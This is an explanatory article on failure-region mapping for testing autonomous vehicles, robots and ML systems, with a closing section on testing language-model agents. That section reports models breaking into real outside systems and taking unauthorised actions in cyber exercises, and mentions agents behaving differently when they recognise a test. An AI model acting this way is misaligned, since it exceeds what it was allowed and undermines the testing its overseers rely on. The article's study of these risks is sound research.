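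The team then drove two J-turns in a car park with a real Mini Cooper, at a low reverse speed where the simulator predicted success. The car turned 179.3° and 170.7°, both within the 10° tolerance. Two successes are weak evidence, since they rule out only failure rates above 78% at 95% confidence. The team did not test the real car where the simulator predicted failure.

The simulated forces did not match those on the real car. In 98 simulated runs under the developers' conditions, sideways acceleration reached about 4.9 g, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt. Yet the simulated body rolled only about a tenth as far as the real one. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect the simulated suspension is too stiff. The simulator may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether the car turns far enough, but a poor guide to how close it comes to rolling over.

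### Many failures from one corner

Search tools often optimise for several measures of danger at once. In a parking test, for example, the tool might look for runs in which the car passes close to a pedestrian at high speed. One run dominates another if it is more dangerous on one measure and no less dangerous on the other. The runs that no other run dominates form the Pareto front, and the search gradually moves towards them.

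Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that a search using Pareto optimization can't cover a failure region well. On a chart of distance against speed, the failures fill an area, while the Pareto front is a curve along the edge of that area. With m measures of danger, the failures fill an m-dimensional region and the front has at most m − 1 dimensions. A similar mismatch arises in the space of test conditions.

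This argument is about where the search ends up. The search also runs tests elsewhere along the way, and testers can keep any failures those tests find. How much of the region those failures cover has to be measured by experiment, so the team counted every failure from every stage.

They tested an industrial system that parks a car by itself while a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. They varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. A grid of 25 × 25 × 25, or 15,625 runs, gave them 558 reference failures. They then measured the average distance from each reference failure z in the set Z to the nearest failure x that a method had found:

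CID = (1/|Z|) Σ min‖z − x‖

CID stands for Coverage Inverted Distance, and a lower value is better. Suppose the reference failures lie along a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A method that finds a hundred failures, all at 0, has a CID of 0.5, while one that finds only three, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, has a CID of 0.09.

Each method had 2,000 runs, and the team repeated each search ten times. The failure counts below come from one search under the broadest definition of failure, while the distances are averages:

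| Method | Failures found | CID, broadest definition | CID, strictest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 89 | 0.073 | 0.272 |
| Genetic algorithm (NSGA-II) | 429 | 0.231 | 0.438 |
| Genetic algorithm with diversity rules | 137 | 0.153 | 0.313 |
| Particle swarm | 57 | 0.106 | 0.451 |

The genetic algorithm found nearly five times as many failures as random testing but left much larger gaps. Adding rules that reward unfamiliar tests, adapted from DeepJanus, reduced the gaps, but they were still larger than those left by random testing. Under the strictest of the three definitions, the difference between random testing and either version of the genetic algorithm could be due to chance. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, random testing covered the failures better under all three definitions.

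Failures were common in both experiments, which helps random testing. They filled between 0.4% and 3.6% of the parking grid, depending on how strictly failure was defined, and between 18% and 27% of the digit grid. If they had filled only 0.01% of a grid, 2,000 random runs would have had an 82% chance of finding none. Under the strictest parking definition, the genetic algorithm found its first failure in iteration 3.4 on average, compared with iteration 10 for random testing. The study is good evidence against judging coverage by the number of failures, but it doesn't show that random testing can map a rare failure region.

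CID is an average, so it barely changes when a method misses a small, separate failure region. If five of the 558 reference failures formed a region one unit from the nearest failure the method had found, they would add only 0.009 to its CID.

In the two-simulator study SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues grouped failures by how the car behaved and counted how many groups each method reached. In the emergency-braking tests, a search guided by a surrogate model found 164 failures on average but reached 11% of the groups, while a search in the detailed simulator alone found 76 and reached 60%. The groups included only failures that at least one method had found, so even a method that reached every group could still have missed other kinds of failure.

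### When the front is the target

A Pareto search makes more sense when testers want the Pareto front itself. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) look for damaged inputs that make a model fail while still resembling the originals. Almost any classifier will fail on a photograph with heavy noise and blur, so that failure is not very informative. The most useful cases combine a large drop in performance with little visible damage, and these form a Pareto front.

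The team combined four kinds of damage at six levels each and ran all 6⁴ = 1,296 configurations on four benchmarks: image classification, duplicate-question detection, and two sets of programming tasks. The true fronts contained 12 to 30 configurations, depending on the benchmark and on how the team measured resemblance.

TestNav recovered the complete fronts after trying between 35.8% and 89.3% of the configurations. Testing in random order would need about 92% to 97% on average, because the last member of the front could be anywhere. TestNav's gain therefore ranged from large to small. Averaged over the whole search, TestNav found the front earliest in only three of the eight comparisons. Simpler searches that combined the two goals into a single score did better in the other five. Arif and colleagues conclude that TestNav's advantage is greatest when the front is broad.

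They also tried steering the search by measures such as how many neurons an image activates. One of these searches matched TestNav's final recovery under one definition of resemblance, but under the other it recovered only 90% of the front, compared with TestNav's 99.3%. The weakest recovered about half. Activating more of a network is evidently not a reliable way to find the failures that matter here.

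These results are compatible with those of Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, because a search can find most of a front and still miss most of the failure region. A tester therefore needs to decide whether to look for the front or the region before choosing a method.

### Using a cheap system to test an expensive one

When testing the real system is expensive, testers may have a cheaper one to try first, such as a simulator. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use the cheaper system (the proxy) to predict where the expensive one (the target) will fail, and correct the prediction with a limited number of tests on the target.

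For each candidate scenario, they take n nearby scenarios in which they have both a proxy result y and a surrogate's prediction ŷ for the target, plus k more with proxy results only. The estimated severity is

average of (ŷ − βy) over the n pairs + β × average of y over the k extra runs

The factor β is larger when the proxy and the predictions rise and fall together. If the two systems are unrelated, β is zero and the proxy has no influence. Suppose five pairs have an average prediction of 0.60 and an average proxy score of 0.50, while 45 extra proxy runs nearby average 0.70. The proxy scores are lower for the five pairs than for the runs around them, so the estimate should rise. With β = 0.45, it becomes 0.60 + 0.45 × (0.70 − 0.50), or 0.69.

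A second rule favours scenarios unlike those already tested. The method groups past tests into clusters and prefers candidates that would start a new cluster or that fall between existing ones. Of these, it keeps the ones likely to cause a failure and spreads each batch of tests across them.

The team tried the method on driving, a robot arm, a walking robot and vehicle detection, and reports finding up to twice as many failures as with competing methods. On the walking robot, with 30 target tests and only two repetitions, about 20% of the method's tests were severe failures, while the rival method found none.

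The vehicle-detection experiment used real street recordings as the target and a synthetic copy as the proxy. Removing parts of the method showed what each contributes:

| Version | Share of tests that failed | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Diversity rule only | 11% | 0.91 |
| No diversity rule and no spreading of batches | 32% | 0.48 |
| No proxy, more surrogate predictions instead | 14% | 0.79 |

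The version that found the most failures had the lowest coverage, and the one with the highest coverage found the fewest. Adding the proxy here raised the share of failures the surrogate recognised from 18% to 49%. It added little on the driving task, where its correlation with the predictions in the failure regions was only about 0.15. A proxy is least helpful when it is wrong about the dangerous conditions, as the simple simulators in SimFusion often were.

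The coverage score measures how far apart the discovered failures are, using squared distances. It doesn't compare them with a known failure region, so it can't show how much of the region a method missed. It can also be higher for a method that covers less of the region. If failures occur all along a line, a method that finds half its failures at each end scores three times as high as one that finds them evenly along the line.

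### One test in every cell

A tester could try to avoid these problems by dividing the space into cells and testing each one. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated surgical robot that withdraws a needle from an eye through a fixed entry port. Two angles and a depth describe the needle's starting position, and the team divided the feasible positions into 5,075 cells.

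Across all the experiments, the needle failed in seven ways, such as hitting tissue before it reached the port, or leaving through the port and then touching the eye from outside. Running one test in every cell revealed three of these. Four random campaigns, which each reached about 52% of the cells, revealed six between them. Four genetic searches, which each reached about 12%, revealed all seven.

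Part of this difference comes from the number of runs, because the four campaigns had 18,412 in total. In 5,075 random runs, one would expect only about three examples of the kinds of failure that the cell-by-cell test missed. But the result shows that the needle can behave differently when it starts from two different points in the same cell.

### More parameters

All of these spaces were small. With ten levels for each of d parameters, a boundary passes through about 10^(d−1) cells. At ten seconds per run, testing each one once would take:

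| Parameters | Boundary cells | Time on one computer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Under 2 minutes |
| 3 | 100 | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 100,000 | 12 days |
| 10 | 1 billion | 317 years |

These times assume that the testers already know which cells to run. A surrogate can estimate the results for untested cells, but *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) points out that it has to be accurate across more of the space than it would need to be to find a single failure.

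The boundary also takes up a larger share of the failure region as the number of parameters, d, increases. If a region is ten cells wide in every direction, the share of its cells on the surface is 1 − 0.8^d, which is 36% for two parameters, 74% for six and 89% for ten. With many parameters, testers can no longer count on a large interior where the neighbours of a failing cell also fail. The J-turn grid is an extreme case, since every pass was next to a failure.

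Two of the six parameters in the J-turn grid had almost no effect, though, and a system with twenty parameters may depend strongly on only four or five. Testers who can identify the important parameters early avoid most of the growth. But a parameter that had no effect in the conditions they tried could still matter in others.

### Islands that no search has touched

A boundary search follows the regions it has already found, as the two-region test of Bayesian safety validation showed. The J-turn search skipped one combination of settings because the combinations on either side of it failed. Every case in the skipped combination does fail, but the search would also have skipped it if it had contained an isolated region of passing cases.

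Testers can check a finished map by running random conditions in the parts they haven't tested. In the J-turn grid, 521 conditions remained untested, and 14 of them were passes. About 100 random runs among them would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one pass. So few runs would have been enough because the islands of passes made up 2.7% of the untested conditions. If an island of failures fills one millionth of the area marked safe, a 95% chance of finding it takes about three million runs, by the rule of three.

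A map can also mark where there is too little evidence to call a region safe or unsafe. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) divides the parameter space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions, and each label holds with high probability. This is more useful than a map with only safe and unsafe regions, but a region marked safe could still contain a small failure region.

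### When the same condition passes and fails

In a noisy simulator, the failure boundary is the set of scenarios whose probability of failure equals a threshold the testers choose. Changing that threshold can move the boundary a long way.

Suppose a car's chance of hitting a parked vehicle falls along a logistic curve as the gap widens, from 90% to 10% over one metre. The 50% contour is in the middle of that metre. The contour for a 1% chance lies 1.05 m beyond the 50% contour, and the contour for a one-in-a-million chance lies 3.14 m beyond it. A map of the 50% contour would classify most of the dangerous strip as safe. The outer contours are much harder to check, because rarer failures take more runs to measure. Testers would probably extrapolate from the curve instead, although its shape in the tail is a guess.

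The smaller J-turn island may be due to chance. It contains two passes out of 96 runs. The team ran each physical condition six times, with different lighting and follow times, so no condition there passed more than twice in six runs. These are probably conditions that usually fail and occasionally pass, and a map with one run per condition would show them as safe or unsafe depending on luck.

Averaging outcomes can also hide rare, severe failures. Parashar and colleagues count a scenario as a failure when its average severity is above a threshold, which was 0.7 for the walking robot. If a scenario scores 0.2 in 95% of runs and 2.0 in the other 5%, its average is 0.29, so it counts as a success.

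### Parameters missing from the map

A map shows only the parameters that testers varied. In the J-turn study, the controller passed 4.9% of its runs in fog, compared with 20.1% in clear weather and 22.6% in rain. The low pass rate in fog is odd because the simulated road was much more slippery in rain. However, only the fog runs began with the car already rolling, at 0.49 m/s. Chandra Shekar and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the fog from that of the starting speed. An engineer who looked only at the weather might spend months working on fog even if the starting speed caused the failures.

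A missing parameter can also make a predictable system look random. If a car fails only when its tyres are cold and nobody records tyre temperature, the same point on the map will sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Repeating the test gives a more precise failure rate, but only for the mix of tyre temperatures in those tests, which may be different in winter. If the testers always use warm tyres, they will never see the failure.

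### After a software update

A map describes one version of the software. Testers can easily rerun the conditions that located the old boundary, but this mainly shows whether the old failure region has moved. Suppose an update repairs System A's failing rectangle and introduces another of the same size, at 7 to 8 m/s with the pedestrian 40 to 42 m ahead. The 40 runs that traced the old rectangle would all pass, but the failure probability would still be 0.36%.

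Jiang and colleagues compared two versions of the surgical robot's controller. The older one had a defect that appeared only when two motors were close to their limits. In random testing, the defective version failed 3.33% of the time and the repaired one 3.39%, so the repair appeared to have no effect. Only about 4% of the random runs came near the motor limits. The defect seemed to add 1.8 percentage points to the failure rate in those runs, or less than 0.1 points across all runs. Detecting a difference that small would have taken nearly half a million random runs of each version.

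The genetic search placed more than half its runs near the motor limits. It recorded failure rates of 91.3% for the defective version and 89.5% for the repaired one, a gap that was large compared with the variation between searches. These percentages are not failure probabilities, because the search was designed to target dangerous conditions, and they can't be used to identify which individual failures the defect caused. But they do show that the two versions behave differently, which the random runs did not detect.

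## What does a map of failures allow that a failure rate does not?

A failure rate applies to one system in one mix of conditions. If the mix changes, because winter arrives or the company moves to another city, testers who kept only the rate have to start again. Testers with a map, even an incomplete one, know which conditions the failures occurred in. They can recalculate the rate for the new mix, keep the system away from those conditions, or look for the fault and repair it.

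### Moving to a foggier city

Suppose a car fails in 1% of foggy runs and 0.001% of all others. If a share w of its runs is foggy, then

P(fail) = 0.01w + 0.00001(1 − w)

| Share of runs in fog | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.011% |
| 10% | 0.10% |

As in the earlier glare example, a company that tested its car where 1% of runs are foggy can work out the other two rows from weather records alone. If it knew only its total of 0.011%, it could only say that the rate in the city with 10% fog was between 0.010%, if every failure had happened in clear weather, and 0.11%, if every failure had happened in fog.

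The same calculation works on a detailed map. Testers multiply the failure probability in each condition by how often that condition occurs in the new operational profile, and add up the results. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate how often a classifier mislabels a random input. They measure the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong in each small neighbourhood, and weight these local results by the operational profile. Testers could therefore replace the profile and keep the local results, provided those results cover the inputs that are common in the new place.

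Re-weighting assumes that the car's software and sensors stay the same and that the new city has no hazards missing from the map, such as trams. It also assumes that fog is equally dangerous in both cities, which may be wrong. Suppose 90% of foggy runs at the old site have thin fog, in which the car fails 0.1% of the time, and the other 10% have dense fog, in which it fails 9.1% of the time. The average failure rate in fog is 1%, as before. If half the foggy runs in the new city have dense fog, the car will fail in 4.6% of foggy runs there, and its overall failure rate will be 0.46% instead of 0.10%. Testers can correct for this if they recorded visibility in metres rather than just "fog".

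Re-weighting also adds no evidence. If 100,000 random runs at the old site produced ten failures in fog and one elsewhere, the estimate for the foggier city depends mostly on the ten fog failures, and its relative error is about 32%. The estimate for a city without fog depends on a single failure, so its 95% interval runs from 0.00003% to 0.006%.

### Staying out of the failure region

The company could also exclude fog from the operational design domain. This would cut the failure rate to 0.001% in either city, but it would rule out 1% of runs in one and 10% in the other. Because fog can form during a journey, the car also needs a run-time monitor, software that checks the current conditions and hands control to something more trustworthy when they become dangerous. One common arrangement, the Simplex architecture, has an advanced controller for normal use, a simpler safe controller, and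 a module that switches between them.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, built a monitor for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The team ran 500 simulations and labelled each moment by whether the aircraft stayed close enough to the centreline shortly afterwards. They then fitted a decision tree, a series of simple questions that ends in a prediction. The questions could be about the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position.

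The resulting monitor raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. In many runs the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor had no information about skid marks. Once Torfah and colleagues added it, the monitor switched control to a stand-in for a human pilot after ten time steps on skid marks, and switched back when the marks ended. The team shows example runs but no failure rates, and the stand-in was a simple program, so the experiment doesn't measure how much safer a real aircraft would be.

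They also trained the monitor to miss fewer dangers, even if it raised more false alarms. This is sensible, but false alarms can also cause harm. Suppose a fog monitor detects 95% of foggy runs and raises a false alarm in 2% of clear ones. If 1% of runs are foggy, it hands over control in 2.9% of all runs, and about two-thirds of those handovers are false alarms. The monitor cuts the system's own failures from 0.011% of runs to 0.0015%. But if one handover in 1,000 goes wrong, handovers add failures in another 0.003% of runs, twice as many as the system's remaining failures.

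The monitor has to react before the system enters the failure region. If the safe controller needs two seconds to take over, a car at 12.5 m/s travels 25 m in that time, so engineers have to set the alarm threshold well outside the failure boundary. Zheng and colleagues recommend using test results to calibrate such thresholds and to tell the monitor's designers which failures to expect.

A monitor built from a map detects only the dangers on the map. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes another kind, which measures how far the current inputs and outputs are from those in training and raises an alert when the distance is too large. This may catch unfamiliar conditions that nobody has mapped. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) recommends reporting such situations to the designers, who can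 add them to the training data.

### Rules that engineers can read

To restrict a system or warn its operator, someone has to describe the failure region in words. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) used decision trees to describe the failure regions of an industrial emergency-braking system. They varied nine parameters in a simulator, including the road, the weather and the pedestrian's path. They counted a run as critical if the system detected a pedestrian with high confidence but the car still hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

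The method alternates between a genetic search for critical runs and a decision tree that divides the space into critical and non-critical regions. The search continues inside the critical regions, and the team then fits a new tree to all the runs. Over 24 hours, the critical regions shrank from an average of 17.2% of the space to 3.5%, and the share of critical runs that the trees classified correctly rose from 50% to 89%. The team measured this share on the same runs it had used to build the trees, so they would probably classify less than 89% of new critical runs correctly.

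One of the resulting rules describes a car that takes a bend with a radius of 15 to 40 m at more than 36 km/h while a pedestrian crosses from a particular patch of roadside at less than 6.1 km/h. The team showed three such regions to three senior engineers at its partner company, IEE. One of the engineers had collaborated on the research. The engineers found the rules understandable and said they matched their intuition. They thought the rules could justify a camera with a wider field of view, or a warning to drivers to slow down on bends in residential areas.

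A rule that contradicts intuition can be more useful than one that confirms it. In the team's early results, bends did not appear critical. The cause turned out to be an error in the sensor's time-to-collision output, which had led the team to label some real collisions as non-critical. A failure rate calculated from those runs would have been too low, and probably nobody would have noticed.

In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) checked their rules on new random inputs. Across 16 test problems, the rules classified 83% of inputs correctly on average. They identified 88% of the failures, and 72% of the inputs they marked as failures did fail.

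These figures would look worse for a system that rarely fails. If they all came from one system, about 37% of its inputs would cause failures, and the rules would wrongly flag about 20% of the passing inputs. With the same error rates on a system that fails in 1% of conditions, only about 4% of the flagged conditions would be real failures. An operator who avoided every flagged condition would be unable to use the system in about a fifth of all conditions. Rules learned for such a system might well be more precise, but testers would have to check.

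Jodat and colleagues wanted to find failures caused by unreasonable tests rather than by faults in the system. One of their rules predicts that an autopilot will fail to reach a set altitude within 500 seconds if the aircraft's nose points down and the throttle is nearly closed for the first 300 seconds. Based on the aircraft's handbook, 47 of the 56 autopilot rules describe such unreasonable tests, while the other nine may point to real faults. Engineers can therefore remove part of the apparent failure region without changing the system, although they may still want a safeguard against a pilot who mistakenly creates those conditions.

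The team also learned seven rules for software that divides network capacity between video calls and other traffic. An expert with more than 25 years of experience approved all seven, and six matched what he expected. The seventh limited the combined traffic in three of the eight priority classes, and he said he could not have worked it out from his own tests and knowledge. It led to an inspection of the source code, which confirmed that those three classes take priority over the others.

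Neither study tested whether engineers draw correct conclusions from the rules. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) reports such a test with 15 computer science students and an image classifier. Software sorted the classifier's mistakes into groups, and the students described what each group had in common. The researchers then collected new images that matched each description and checked whether the classifier did at least 20 percentage points worse on them.

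Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 51% were correct. The share was 73% with the better of two grouping tools and 35% when students saw only a random sample of mistakes. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on only 25% of the groups made by the two tools. A description that fitted most of the pictures in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few.

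Engineers might do better than these students, because a rule with named parameters and numerical limits leaves less to interpret than a page of photographs. They should still test their understanding of a failure region on new runs, which is usually easy in a simulator. A decision tree can also mention only the parameters that testers set in advance, as *DeepHyperion* (2021) points out, and the real cause may lie in the system's behaviour. *DeepHyperion* instead arranges tests on a grid of features and tries to fill as much of it as possible.

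### Repairing what the search finds

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, go a step further and search for failures and repairs together. They give each combination of a design d and a condition x a cost J(d, x), which is higher when the outcome is worse. Their method then works as follows:

1. It starts with a set of random designs and a set of random conditions.
2. It draws new designs with probability proportional to p(d) · e^(−average cost over the current conditions). Here p(d) is low for designs that would be impractical to build.
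3. It takes the best of these designs and draws new conditions with probability proportional to p(x) · e^(J(d, x)).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, so that each repair has to cope with the failures of the design before it.

The method therefore draws conditions that are both likely and harmful. It draws two conditions equally often when one is 100 times rarer but has a cost 4.6 higher, since e^4.6 is about 100. Alternating between finding failures and repairing the design matters because a repair can move the failure region, so a design tuned only to the old failures may have new ones.

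Dawson and Fan tried this on problems that included drones flying in formation through uncertain wind and a power grid that can lose transmission lines. They ran the final designs in 100,000 random conditions. On both problems, two simpler methods appeared to have repaired every failure they predicted, but many of the random runs still went badly. The new method's predicted failures were a good guide to the worst of the random runs. Its power-grid designs cost more to operate in good conditions, but far fewer of their runs went badly wrong.

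The researchers also repaired the policy of a real robot arm that had been knocking over a bottle, and showed the arm pushing the bottle aside without tipping it. The method can find only failures that the simulator models, and it requires the probability of each disturbance. It collects likely failures without tracing the whole boundary of the failure region, so the 100,000 random runs were an important check, and a company would need such runs after any repair.

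### Choosing tests for the track

Tests with a real vehicle are slow and expensive, so testers must choose them carefully. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used simulation to choose tests for a self-driving car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian starts, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. They simulated many combinations in a digital copy of the site, grouped the safe and unsafe results, and picked representative cases from each group to run on the track.

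On the track, the car behaved unsafely in five of the eight runs that the simulator had marked as unsafe, and in one of them it hit the pedestrian dummy. Of the runs marked as safe, 6.7% were unsafe. A run from the simulated failure region was therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe as one from outside it. With only eight runs, the true share of unsafe runs in that region could be anywhere from 24% to 91%, but even at 24%, testing inside the region would reveal failures more often than testing outside it.

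Testing on both sides of the boundary between success and failure also checks whether the map is accurate. The two real J-turns tested only the side where the simulator predicted success.

### Can a map support a stated failure rate?

A map of failures can help bound the overall probability of failure if testers add random runs. Let M be the region that the map marks as failing, perhaps with a safety margin around it. Any failure lies either inside M or outside it. The probability of a failure inside M can't be greater than P(M), the share of real use that falls there, and testers can calculate P(M) from the operational profile.

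For the rest of the space, testers draw n fresh runs from the operational profile, skipping any condition inside M. If none of them fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate outside M below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Therefore

P(fail) ≤ P(M) + [1 − P(M)] × 3/n ≤ P(M) + 3/n

This limit holds even if the map is inaccurate. If M misses part of the failure region, the fresh runs can still land there. If M is too large, P(M) is larger than necessary, so the limit is looser.

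The runs have to be fresh, because if testers draw M around every failure they have seen, all the remaining runs will be passes simply because of how M was drawn. If one of the fresh runs fails, testers can keep M as it is and replace 3/n with 4.74/n, or they can enlarge M to include the new failure, which requires another n fresh runs.

For System A, from the pedestrian example, M could be the failing rectangle with a margin of 0.1 m/s and 0.1 m on each side, which has a probability of 0.48%. Suppose 3,000 fresh runs outside it all pass. The limit is then 0.48% + 0.10%, or 0.58%. Without a map, 3,000 random runs would produce about 11 failures and an upper limit of 0.61%, so the map has hardly improved the estimate. It becomes much more valuable when engineers use it to keep the car out of M:

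| What engineers do about M | Limit after 3,000 clean runs | Limit after 3 million clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58% | 0.48% |
| Add a monitor that misses 5% of cases | 0.12% | 0.024% |
| Exclude M completely | 0.10% | 0.0001% |

The table assumes that every handover succeeds. Excluding M removes the known risk, but the 3/n term stays because it concerns failures that nobody has found. Testers still need three million clean runs to show that the rate is below one in a million, as they would for a system with no known faults.

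A restriction can also change the operational profile. If the car no longer cruises at 12 to 13 m/s, it will spend more time at other speeds, and testers should draw the fresh runs from the new mix of speeds. If those runs take place in a simulator, the limit applies to the car's failure rate in simulation.

A thorough search outside M that finds no failures is also some evidence of reliability. An assessor could include it as prior confidence in conservative Bayesian inference, which could reduce the number of random runs needed. It is hard to decide how much confidence a search deserves when it can miss whole islands, as the J-turn search did. Companies could find out by planting artificial faults in their software and recording how often the search finds them.

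### Safety cases and standards

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers are expected to reduce the known hazards and to show that the unknown ones pose an acceptably small risk. The combined limit fits this division, since P(M) measures the known hazards and 3/n limits the unknown ones.

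UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, asks for a safety case and leaves the choice of tests largely to the company. For System A, a safety case based on a map might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The known failures lie inside M | Runs on both sides of the boundary |
| The simulator puts the boundary in the right place | Track tests inside and outside M |
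| The car stays out of M | Tests of the speed restriction, and driving logs |
| Failures elsewhere are rare | Fresh random runs outside M |

UL 4600 also expects companies to monitor safety indicators after release. A useful indicator would be how often cars enter M despite the restriction. A rise could mean that the restriction has stopped working or that traffic has changed, and engineers could respond before anyone was hurt.

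Dong and colleagues provide templates for safety cases with numerical claims. They start from a target for the whole system, such as being at least as safe as a human, and use hazard analysis and fault trees to work out how reliable each learned component must be. The assessor must then judge how carefully the developers carried out each step of the reliability estimate, including the operational profile.

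Zheng and colleagues list combining such different kinds of evidence as an open research problem, along with keeping a certification valid as a system changes. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 workshop, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". In one of their case studies, engineers combined a structured safety argument with run-time monitoring for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes. In another, monitors for a robot arm that grasps space debris detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced. The same experiments showed that some requirements that looked satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

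Failure maps seem to be rare in certification. The clearest example is Xwing's use of the runway detector results in its application. Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 specifies how accurate a failure map must be, so a company that relies on a map has to persuade its assessor that it is accurate enough.

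## Do the same limits hold for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads instructions, chooses a next step and acts through software tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its failures include deleting the wrong files, giving dangerous advice and attacking other people's computers. The calculation of how many failure-free test runs are needed to support a reliability claim is the same for agents as for cars. Mapping failures is harder for agents because text has no equivalent of speed or distance. Agents can also behave differently when they recognise a test or see each other's work.

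### A million queries a day

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer will produce one a day on average if it receives a million queries a day. By the rule of three, showing that an agent fails less than once in a million runs takes three million runs without a failure. Bhardwaj (2026), who presents the agent-testing framework *AgentAssay*, puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so three million runs would cost $15 million to $45 million.

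Testing an agent against even a modest standard takes many runs. Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases where the confidence interval around the pass rate includes the required rate. If an agent has to succeed 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its test runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 100 runs and a pass after 200.

An agent's failure rate also depends heavily on which runs testers count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which the company's models had broken into real outside systems, or one per 120 million transcripts. All four happened in security exercises that a configuration error had connected to the internet. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access had found three of them, or one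 in 47,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran another set of exercises with internet access deliberately on and the model's usual security safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These figures cover different models and slightly different failures, but much of the gap between them must come from the conditions in which the models ran.

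### How far apart are two prompts?

A surrogate model needs a measure of distance between test conditions. Speeds have a natural one, since 12.5 m/s is close to 12.6 m/s, but prompts don't. Testers could count the words that differ between two prompts, but they couldn't tell from the count whether the language model would respond similarly to both.

Angell and colleagues used another model to reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ordinary ways each, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to every version. One question asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for that question and 1.5 in a thousand for a version that asked for ways to "belittle" someone.

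The first of those figures is far too small to check by plain sampling, so the true gap may be smaller. The high-risk estimates are easier to check, and they agreed with the results when the team sampled answers to the riskiest versions directly.

Testers therefore have to define "near the boundary". They can use a threshold probability of failure, as in a noisy simulator. This definition doesn't require a measure of distance between prompts, but it also gives them no way to predict the result for the next prompt.

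### The same prompt, ten thousand times

A language model usually picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to five small open models, first taking a single answer made up of the likeliest words and then sampling 10,000 answers per query:

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, single answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
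|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of queries that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so it is not a failure probability. It also depends on the language model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries even if every answer were harmless. The judge in this experiment probably made fewer such errors, since it flagged at least one answer for only 18% of Olmo's queries.

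### Estimating the chance of a rare output

Early work on this problem used a much simpler kind of failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random input would make a model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) next. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, including English and Spanish text. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in that many runs, so its measured probability has a relative error of nearly 50%.

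The study compared two main approaches. One is importance sampling, which more often draws inputs that favour the target token. The other uses activations, the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. It splits each activation into the part that favours the target token and the rest, then pairs every first part with every second part. A thousand runs give a million combinations, but the estimate is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

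On two of the models, importance sampling had average error scores of 2.2 to 3.3. The recombination method scored 3.8 and 4.9, and a constant guess scored 6.5 and 6.9. The scores appear to be squared errors in the natural logarithm. If so, a typical importance-sampling estimate was wrong by a factor of four to six, and a constant guess by a factor of about 13.

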